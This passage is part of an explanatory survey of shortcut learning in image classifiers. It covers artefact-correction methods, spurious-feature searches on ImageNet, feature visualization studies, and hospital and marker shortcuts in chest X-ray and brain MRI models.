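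The results on ImageNet were uneven. The researchers pasted each artefact onto all the validation images from 100 categories and compared the corrected network with one that had received ordinary extra training. With the jigsaw pattern, the second network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected one kept about 50%. Correction also helped clearly with the Chinese characters on cartons and slightly with the mannequin heads. The garbage-truck watermark was bright in the heatmaps but hardly affected either network, so a cue can receive a lot of relevance without changing many of the model's answers.

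The second method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), needs no retraining. The researchers first find the direction v in a layer's activations that separates images with the artefact from images without it. They then replace the activations a of every image with

h(a) = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of the clean images. This sets the component along v to its typical clean value and leaves everything else alone. For example, if v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2), an image with activations (5, 3) ends up with (1, 3).

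Anders and colleagues applied this to ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Researchers already knew that colourful sticking plasters appeared only beside melanocytic naevi, which are harmless moles. A model that takes a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. The team trained a version of VGG-16 that reached 82% accuracy on held-out photographs. They then shifted the activations at its tenth layer in the plaster direction and measured the average probabilities on the training photographs:

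| | Correct diagnosis | Harmless mole |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Shifted towards "plaster" | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Shifted, then corrected | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The recovery was close to guaranteed, because the correction removes the same direction that the test added. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a real plaster beside a melanoma. The heatmaps of unaltered photographs are better evidence, because relevance moved from the plasters to the moles after correction, although the researchers illustrate this with only three images.

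A correction can also remove too much. On a dataset of faces, the same team tried to stop a gender classifier from treating shirt collars as a sign of being male. The direction they removed seems to have captured visible ears as well, and the collar's relevance did not reliably fall in pictures of women. Overall accuracy fell, but some drop is expected after removing a cue that helps on the test set, so it is hard to tell a successful correction from a damaged model by accuracy alone.

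### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

All the models so far learned from labelled pictures. Developers often start instead from a model that has learned, without task labels, to turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation. They then train a small classifier on top for each new task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in the representations themselves. A flaw there can spread to every classifier built on the model.

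Since these models do not predict a label, the researchers explained why a model treats two images as similar. They measured similarity as the dot product of the two representations, meaning that they multiplied matching entries and added up the results. An extension of LRP called BiLRP divides this total among pairs of regions, one from each image:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

Φ_k(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, and ⊗ multiplies every score in one heatmap by every score in the other. A high score for a pair of logos means that the logos together raise the similarity the model computes between the two images.

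BiLRP revealed this pattern in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a text logo in the corner. PubMedCLIP, a version adapted to radiology, linked COVID-19 X-rays through their written annotations, and a classifier built on it wrongly flagged 10 of 25 COVID-free scans from the more varied of two sources. In the garbage truck photographs, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered crops of the same photograph, used the truck itself. But in photographs of fish, all three general-purpose models responded to the people in the picture rather than the fish.

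Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these habits more to the training method than to flaws in the data. Text in an image often helps a model match the image with its caption. A person in the centre of a photograph tends to appear in both of the crops that the model has to match, so it can easily match them without using the fish.

They also studied anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of flawless products and flag anything that differs. One simple detector, *D2Neighbors*, measures how far a new picture's pixels are from those of the most similar flawless examples. An adapted form of LRP showed that part of its anomaly score came from very fine detail in the background. The researchers then switched to a smoother method of resizing the pictures, which improved image quality but removed that detail. The detector then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%.

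| Model and task | Change to the test images | Original score | Score after change | With correction, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | Logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | Only images with people | 82.2% | 78.6% | not tested |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | Only images with people | 83.1% | 75.6% | not tested |
| *D2Neighbors*, product defects | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
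| PatchCore, product defects | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The defect scores are F1 scores, which account for both missed defects and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a trained network. The researchers corrected CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and they corrected the detectors by blurring the incoming images. Both corrections change the shared model, so developers don't have to repeat them for each task.

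The truck test is the stronger of the two photographic tests because the researchers added the cue themselves, and an ordinary model trained on labelled data lost only 0.6 points on the same images. The fish test used different photographs instead of edited ones, and the ordinary model lost 2 points on them, so some of the drop for SimCLR and Barlow Twins may be due to harder pictures.

Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them, at least for anomaly detection. Every detector in that study relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases, and combining several detectors reduced the problem.

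### Comparing corrections when data are scarce

Many correction methods need group labels, which record both the category of each image and whether it contains the artefact. For the horse classifier, the four groups would be horses with the notice, horses without it, other pictures with it and other pictures without it. Researchers often assume that these labels exist. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested what happens when SpRAy has to supply them.

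They compared five ways of repairing a model that already has a shortcut:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- Group Distributionally Robust Optimization trains the model to reduce its error on whichever group it handles worst.
- P-ClArC removes the artefact's direction from the activations, as in the skin-lesion experiment.
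- Right Reason ClArC continues training with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates slightly altered images that would flip the model's decision and uses them to extend the training set. It is the only one of the five that needs no group labels.

Delzer and Bender tested the methods on synthetic and real images, with simple and complex artefacts. Squares, one of the synthetic datasets, has one feature that should determine the category and another that merely accompanies it. They made two versions of each dataset, spreading the artefact symmetrically across the categories in one and asymmetrically in the other. They kept the data scarce and the spurious correlation very strong in both the training and validation images. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

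The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved performance most consistently. Bender also co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so the ranking would be more convincing if an independent team reproduced it.

SpRAy had trouble labelling the groups when the features were complex or one group was very small. These conditions are also difficult for the correction methods, which depend on the rare images that break the spurious correlation. Labelling the groups by hand is often impractical for a large collection.

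Even with correct labels, developers have to choose each method's settings by checking results on validation images. If only four of those images belong to the rarest group, a single image changes that group's accuracy by 25 percentage points, so a setting may score best by luck. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made the choice of models and settings unreliable. Earlier evaluations had often avoided the problem by including many images from the rare groups in the validation set, but developers in fields such as medical diagnosis may not be able to do this.

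## ImageNet classifiers seen through their internal features

A heatmap marks the parts of one photograph that a model relied on, and SpRAy sorts many such heatmaps into groups. Feature visualization instead produces a picture of what some part of the model responds to in general. In an early example, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented synthetic images that one of Google's classifiers strongly recognised as dumbbells, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The three engineers suggested that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They reported no intervention test, such as running the classifier on a bare arm, so the pictures only suggested a shortcut.

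Later researchers mapped whole layers of a network and then searched all 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet benchmark.

### How researchers make the pictures

*Feature Visualization* (2017) sets out the technique using InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won ImageNet's classification contest in 2014. A network of this type applies the same detectors to every patch of an image, and the outputs of one detector across all the patches form a channel. The search starts from random noise, and its target can be one neuron, a whole channel or the score for a class. Each step changes the image x to

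x + η · ∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) is the gradient of the target's activation and η sets the size of the step.

Without further constraints, this usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the target strongly but looks like nothing in particular. Researchers use three main remedies:

- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, though they also weaken genuine edges.
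- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second model treats as realistic.

Learned priors give the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior. This is a serious problem when looking for shortcuts, because a prior that had also learned from photographs of people lifting dumbbells could have supplied the arms.

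A simpler approach than optimizing an image is to look at the photographs that activate the target most. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization is more informative because it separates what causes the activation from what only occurs alongside the cause. But a single optimized image can show too little of what the target responds to. One neuron's image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Optimizing several images together, with a penalty for similarity, produced some without eyes and showed that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated it.

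Some neurons respond to unrelated things. One responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single name fits it. (Sparse autoencoders, covered in the section on language models, are a later attempt to separate such mixtures.)

### The activation atlas and the baseball

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, visualized common combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They built an atlas of a layer of InceptionV1 as follows:

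1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. Lay out the million lists of activations on a flat map with UMAP, a method that places similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. Use feature inversion to create an image whose activations match each average.
5. Label each cell with the class it supports most.

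For the fourth step, let v be a cell's average and h the activations that the synthetic image produces at one position. The researchers maximised

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the usual objective, h · v, multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. The extra factor favours images that activate the right combination of neurons over images that simply activate them strongly. For the labels, they estimated the effect of h on each class score as h multiplied by the gradient of that score, then averaged the estimates over the cell.

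To compare two similar classes, the researchers plotted activations by how much more each supported one class than the other. In the plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. In the last layer they mapped, the matching activations supported various types of ball, "baseball" most of all. The researchers inferred that one detector was responding to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth.

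If they were right, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should push the network towards "great white shark". They pasted a small baseball into the picture, and the top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

The researchers then tested ten of these patches, each on 1,000 training photographs from the relevant class. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended class in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the original patch was not just covering evidence for the original class.

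The baseball exposed a mistake in which the network seems to have confused two patterns that look alike. This is probably not a spurious correlation in the sense used here, because nothing suggests that baseballs tended to appear beside sharks in the training photographs. The network's use of noodles as evidence for "wok" over "frying pan" is closer to an ordinary shortcut. The researchers suspect that the training set showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect than adding the baseball did.

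A Google blog post (Carter, 2019) showed atlases for single classes that included other possible shortcuts. The atlas for "red fox" contained wooded and snowy backgrounds as well as ears and snouts, and the one for "ibex" contained rocky hillsides. The post reports no intervention tests of these backgrounds.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues point out that many comparisons yield no useful patch and that they tested only one model. An atlas also leaves out anything missing from the sampled photographs, and averaging over a badly chosen grid can hide a feature. Computer-optimized patches fool networks far more reliably than theirs. The baseball result is notable because people predicted the error from a picture before testing it.

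### Labelling units as core or spurious

ImageNet's 1,000 classes form almost 500,000 pairs, far too many to compare by eye. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) narrowed the search by asking crowd workers about a few units per class. The paper defines a visual feature as core if it is always part of the object, and as spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it.

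The units came from an adversarially trained, or "robust", network. Such a network trains on images slightly altered to cause mistakes, so that it learns to resist the alterations. Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, but people can more often recognise what their units respond to. Optimising an image to activate one of these units also tends to produce visible objects or textures instead of noise.

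The network's second-to-last layer had 2,048 units. To choose which ones to show, Singla and Feizi computed the importance of unit j for class i:

importance = (average activation of unit j on images classified as i) × (weight from unit j to the score for i)

For example, a unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the class score on average. They kept the five most important units for each class. For each unit, workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and copies of those images altered to raise the activation further. The altered copies helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit was responding to the wires.

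Five workers judged each unit, and a feature counted as spurious if most of them thought it was a separate object or part of the background. The first study covered 232 classes, chosen by combining the 50 most and 50 least accurately classified classes across several models. Workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs as spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

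A label based on five images might not apply to others. For each spurious unit, the researchers therefore collected the 65 photographs of the class that activated it most and asked new workers to compare heatmaps from the top and bottom of that set. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

To find out whether ordinary networks relied on these features, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted regions:

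altered image = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here z is the noise, σ sets its strength, and the heatmap m, with values from 0 to 1, controls how much noise each pixel receives. They chose noise over black patches because the networks had never trained on images with blacked-out regions. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 95.4% of their pictures of drakes correctly. Light noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

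The broader results are harder to interpret than the drake result. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region. A single such pair of regions was enough for a class to count. Across four ordinary networks, noise on spurious regions and noise on core regions reduced accuracy by similar amounts on average. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region, but the drops might be similar because noise disrupts recognition wherever it falls. The two averages also came from different sets of images.

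Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. Of the 5,000 class-unit pairs, 630 were spurious, spread across 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five units were spurious. One unit, which probably responded to mountains, was spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Workers confirmed that the heatmaps consistently highlighted one feature for 96% of the core pairs but only 87% of the spurious ones, so the spurious labels are less dependable.

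The same researchers also trained networks on images with noise outside the core regions, while penalising sensitivity to the noisy areas. Accuracy on images with noisy surroundings rose by 12 percentage points, with no loss on clean images. Some of this gain was to be expected because the networks had trained on the same type of noise. They add that removing every spurious feature would be unwise, because a bright flame, for example, can hide a matchstick and is then good evidence that the matchstick is there.

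### Features that trigger a class without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as those that are enough to make a network predict a class when the object is absent. A network that uses water to help it recognise a drake has a less serious problem if it doesn't also label ponds without drakes as drakes.

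They also replaced single units with combinations of units. A layer with 2,048 units has to serve 1,000 classes, so one unit often matters to several of them, and the most important units for a class can all respond to much the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and applied it to each class separately. For an image x, let ψ(x) be the list of unit activations, each multiplied by its weight for the class, and let ψ̄ be the average of these lists over the class's training images. If v_l is the l-th direction, its contribution to the class score is

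α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ · ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v_l⟩

The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average along v_l. The first is the sum of the entries of v_l, which converts that distance into points on the class score. The class score is the sum of all the α_l plus a constant.

An invented network has two units and the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). An image exceeds the class average by 4 on the first unit and 3 on the second. Its distance along the first direction is 0.8 · 4 + 0.6 · 3 = 5. The entries of that direction add up to 1.4, so it contributes 5 · 1.4 = 7 points. The image's distance along the second direction is 0.6 · 4 − 0.8 · 3 = 0, so that direction contributes nothing. If the first direction represents a bird feeder, the feeder therefore accounts for all 7 points that the image gains over the average.

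The researchers screened each class in four steps, again using a robust network:

1. For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, start from a plain grey image and adjust it to maximise α_l.
2. Keep the ten directions whose synthetic images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
3. Show a person each synthetic image, the five training photographs with the highest α_l, and heatmaps for all six.
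4. Mark the direction as spurious only if the synthetic image mainly shows something other than the object, the photographs consistently contain that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlight it.

Starting from a grey image avoids carrying over content from an existing photograph. For "hummingbird", one synthetic image showed a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training photographs, and another 15% showed part of one.

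One machine-learning researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 directions as spurious. A second person reviewed those and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 directions in 233 classes. The reviewer checked only the marked directions, so this step could not find spurious ones that the first researcher had missed.

These totals are lower than the 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes that Singla and colleagues found, but they come from stricter criteria. Neither number is a full count of ImageNet's shortcuts. The stricter search found some that Singla and colleagues had not identified, such as the bird feeder for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

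### Confirmation on real photographs

To confirm that these features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They ranked the nine million pictures in OpenImages, another photo collection, by α_l and inspected the top results. Their robust network and three ordinary networks all labelled pictures of feeders or red flowers as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and plants as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures contained bees, which have their own ImageNet class, but the networks still labelled these pictures as hummingbirds. The photographs are real and unedited, so pasted patches or added noise can't explain the mistakes.

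The team then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the object. A network's score for a class is the chance that it gives a higher class probability to a randomly chosen real example than to a randomly chosen photograph from this set. A score of 1 means that it always ranks the real example higher, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are some of the average scores:

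| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more categories, including bird feeders and flags. A network that has learned "bird feeder" as a separate class should be less likely to treat feeders as evidence of hummingbirds. But the improvement was uneven, and "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained difficult.

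SpuFix is the team's correction. It subtracts the positive contributions of the known spurious directions from the class score:

corrected score = f(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

In the invented example, SpuFix would subtract the 7 points that came from the feeder. The method needs no retraining. To transfer it to other networks, the researchers found the direction in each that varied most closely with α_l over the class's training images. The gains were largest for the robust network in which they had found the features. That network's accuracy fell slightly, to 56.8%, partly because some test photographs barely show the object and the network had been using the surroundings to classify them correctly.

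The scores don't measure error rates on everyday photographs, because a picture entered the test set only if at least two of four chosen networks had already mistaken it for the class. The researchers also collected, without this filter, ten pictures each of bird feeders, of buildings or canals without gondolas, and of US flags without flagpoles. The robust network labelled six of the feeder pictures as hummingbirds, eight of the building or canal pictures as gondolas and seven of the flag pictures as flagpoles. After SpuFix, those numbers fell to three, four and zero. The sample is small, but it shows that the mistakes also occur on pictures that weren't selected for having already fooled the networks.

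### Vision transformers

ViT-B in the table is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Singla and colleagues tested 42 models with their noise method and found transformers more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50. Spurious ImageNet shows no such pattern. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, ViT-B scored higher than the convolutional ConvNeXt-L. The two tests measure different things, since a network can lose accuracy when noise is added to an object's surroundings without predicting the object's class from those surroundings alone.

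Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, developed a test specific to this type of network. It does not picture internal features, but it removes part of an image without putting a cover in its place. A transformer can process a shorter sequence, so the researchers simply leave a token out. For an image of 196 tokens, the influence of token k is

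ζ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the network's confidence in the correct class and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without token k. They then compare tokens outside a human-drawn box around the object with tokens inside it. One index divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

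The two indices can give conflicting results. Suppose 150 tokens lie outside the box and only one of them, which contains a watermark, has any influence. Removing it lowers the confidence by 0.30. The 46 tokens inside have an average influence of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.10. The average index is then (0.30 / 150) / 0.02 = 0.1, which looks harmless, but the maximum index is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, which reveals the watermark's influence.

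On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture relied on an object's surroundings to substantially different degrees, depending on their training. In certain classes, several networks relied on watermarks or background artefacts in many images. The method can miss a watermark that lies across the object, because the watermark's tokens fall inside the object's box. Removing one token at a time may also understate a cue that appears twice, since the network can still use the other copy.

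### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

Activation atlases and the ImageNet searches depend on people being able to tell from pictures what a unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs that strongly activated the channel. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than non-experts.

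This result does not refute the main argument for synthetic images, because a photograph can help someone predict an activation even if they mistake something that appears with the cause for the cause itself. If dumbbells always appear with arms, a person who thinks a dumbbell detector responds to arms will still choose the right photograph.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Someone who knew what caused the activation should know which square would reduce it less. Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% with none. Photographs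 and the other types of reference image gave 66% to 67%, so synthetic images had no measurable advantage over them, even though the task was supposed to suit synthetic images best.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks and found that no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images wherever the study compared the two. With photographs, people scored about 80% when choosing between extreme cases, but their performance dropped sharply on harder versions of the task. Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which supports using robust networks in the ImageNet searches. Those searches showed labellers photographs and heatmaps as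 well as synthetic images.

None of these experiments asked people to find a shortcut, so they don't measure how many shortcuts the pictures reveal or miss. The pictures also may not represent what a network does with ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can mislead.

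## Medical scans: classifiers that learned the hospital or the image processing

Researchers can train a classifier on one hospital's scans and run it on another's, where marks left by the first hospital's staff and equipment should no longer predict the disease. This external test gives them a result to compare with the displays. In two well-known chest X-ray studies, researchers found a drop in accuracy at other hospitals before they turned to the displays.

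### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Pneumonia was far more common in the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) and Indiana University's network (1.0%).

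They measured accuracy by AUC, as in Spurious ImageNet. AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together reached 0.931 on new scans from those two systems but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

The same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. It could do better on the mixture than on either part by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan scores 0.861, because about 91% of the positive scans came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones from NIH. The rule therefore ranks about 73% of random pairs of one positive and one negative scan correctly. In another 25%, both scans come from the same system and the rule is right half the time, which gives 0.73 +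 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital each scan came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. They made their heatmaps from this network, not from the pneumonia model. The maps were brightest at the corners and on the metal tokens that staff place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The cue also extended beyond the tokens. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

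These heatmaps explain how a network can recognise a hospital, but not whether the pneumonia model did so. A further experiment gives better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with the same overall pneumonia rate but a different split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
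|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on scans from the hospitals they had trained on and the worse they tended to do on scans from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its scans were positive, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the models used the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

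A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable emergency department scans from its portable inpatient scans without a single error. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards, so a model could use the department to help predict it. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images that the emergency department's scans had inverted colours, which made air appear white.

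### COVID-19 classifiers trained on separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 scans from one source and their other scans from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers on data collected this way to see what they would learn. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, published studies gave instructions for building models instead of the trained models, so the team built hundreds of variants. Their findings therefore come from reconstructions, not the original classifiers.

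The team assembled two datasets:

| | Source of COVID-19 scans | Source of other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub-COVID: 408 images from scientific papers and websites | NIH: 112,120 images from one American hospital |
| Dataset II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 images from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | PadChest: 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia |

DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on new scans from the same dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. They describe this as losing half of the predictive performance, which is about right if performance means the advantage over guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. By that measure, the models kept (0.76 − 0.5) / (0.992 − 0.5) ≈ 53% of their performance.

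Models trained on Dataset II did even worse elsewhere, with scores falling from 0.995 to 0.70. The researchers had expected this dataset to be safer because both of its sources came from the same region, but the sources still differed in many ways. For example, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 58% of the COVID-19 scans but only 5% of the others.

Performance can drop on external data for reasons other than spurious correlations, and the team checked several. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the network's complexity did not explain it. Another possible reason was a difference in how visible the disease was. The COVID-19 images in scientific papers might have shown unusually clear disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted Spanish scans as positive only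 if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

### From heatmaps to edited scans

DeGrave and colleagues then used heatmaps to look for the cause of the drop. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baseline images, here COVID-negative scans from the training set. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted features that radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19: left/right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

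The team also trained a pair of image generators, G and F. G turns a negative scan into one that looks positive, and F does the reverse. Two further networks are trained to distinguish generated scans from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic results. Training also penalises differences between a scan x and F(G(x)), the result of converting it and then converting it back, which discourages needless changes. The generators altered the lungs in ways that match real signs of COVID-19, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

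The generators learned from the scans, not from the classifiers, so their pictures show cues that a classifier could use. When the team ran the classifiers on the converted scans, the classifiers usually assigned the scans to the opposite class. The changes as a whole therefore affect the classifiers' output, but this test can't show which changes matter, because the lungs had changed too.

In more specific intervention tests, the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative scan and recorded the model's output in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. For the negative scan, the output rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive scan, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99%, so other features kept the prediction positive.

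As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four raised the negative scan's output more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive scan's output as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative scan to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 scans, raised the output by about 6.5. The heatmaps had suggested both swapping the marker and moving the shoulders.

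### What a display adds to an external test

The external test showed that the COVID-19 classifiers had a problem, and the displays suggested what it might be. A developer who knows only that the AUC fell to 0.76 can't tell whether to crop out the markers, correct the labels or collect different scans. Displays can also reveal a problem without external data. The COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH scan correctly, which hid its false positives on scans from the other source. Scoring each source separately also exposes the problem, but it requires knowing where each scan came from, and the similarity display does not.

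An external test can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients. A heatmap centred on the tube would be a warning. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on external scans too, so even the 0.76 may partly come from shortcuts.

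In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, Janizek warns that problems become clear only over many images. Cues spread across the whole scan are hard to spot even then, because a heatmap has no particular place to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for these cues in the data instead. The researchers built classifiers that each respond to one suspected cue, such as sharpness, and checked whether each could separate the COVID-19 scans from the others. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method covers only cues that researchers already suspect, and it tests the data rather than a diagnostic model.

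### Alzheimer's disease and the edge of the brain

Before training a classifier on brain scans, researchers often run software that removes the skull from the image, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues suspected that this step gives the classifier an unintended cue (*Pfungst and Clever Hans*, 2025).

They used 990 MRI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the widely used ADNI collection. They prepared each scan with and without the skull. They also made black-and-white versions, in which every point brighter than a threshold becomes white and the rest black. This keeps shapes but erases the contrast between grey and white matter. They then trained the same type of network on each of the eight versions, up to 30 times with different data splits and starting weights. The average accuracies were:

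| Version | Whole head | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Tinauer and colleagues describe performance as comparable across all configurations. That is fair for the skull-stripped scans, where erasing the grey levels lowered performance by at most 3.5 percentage points, but not for the whole-head scans, where performance ranged from 62.5% to 78.0%.

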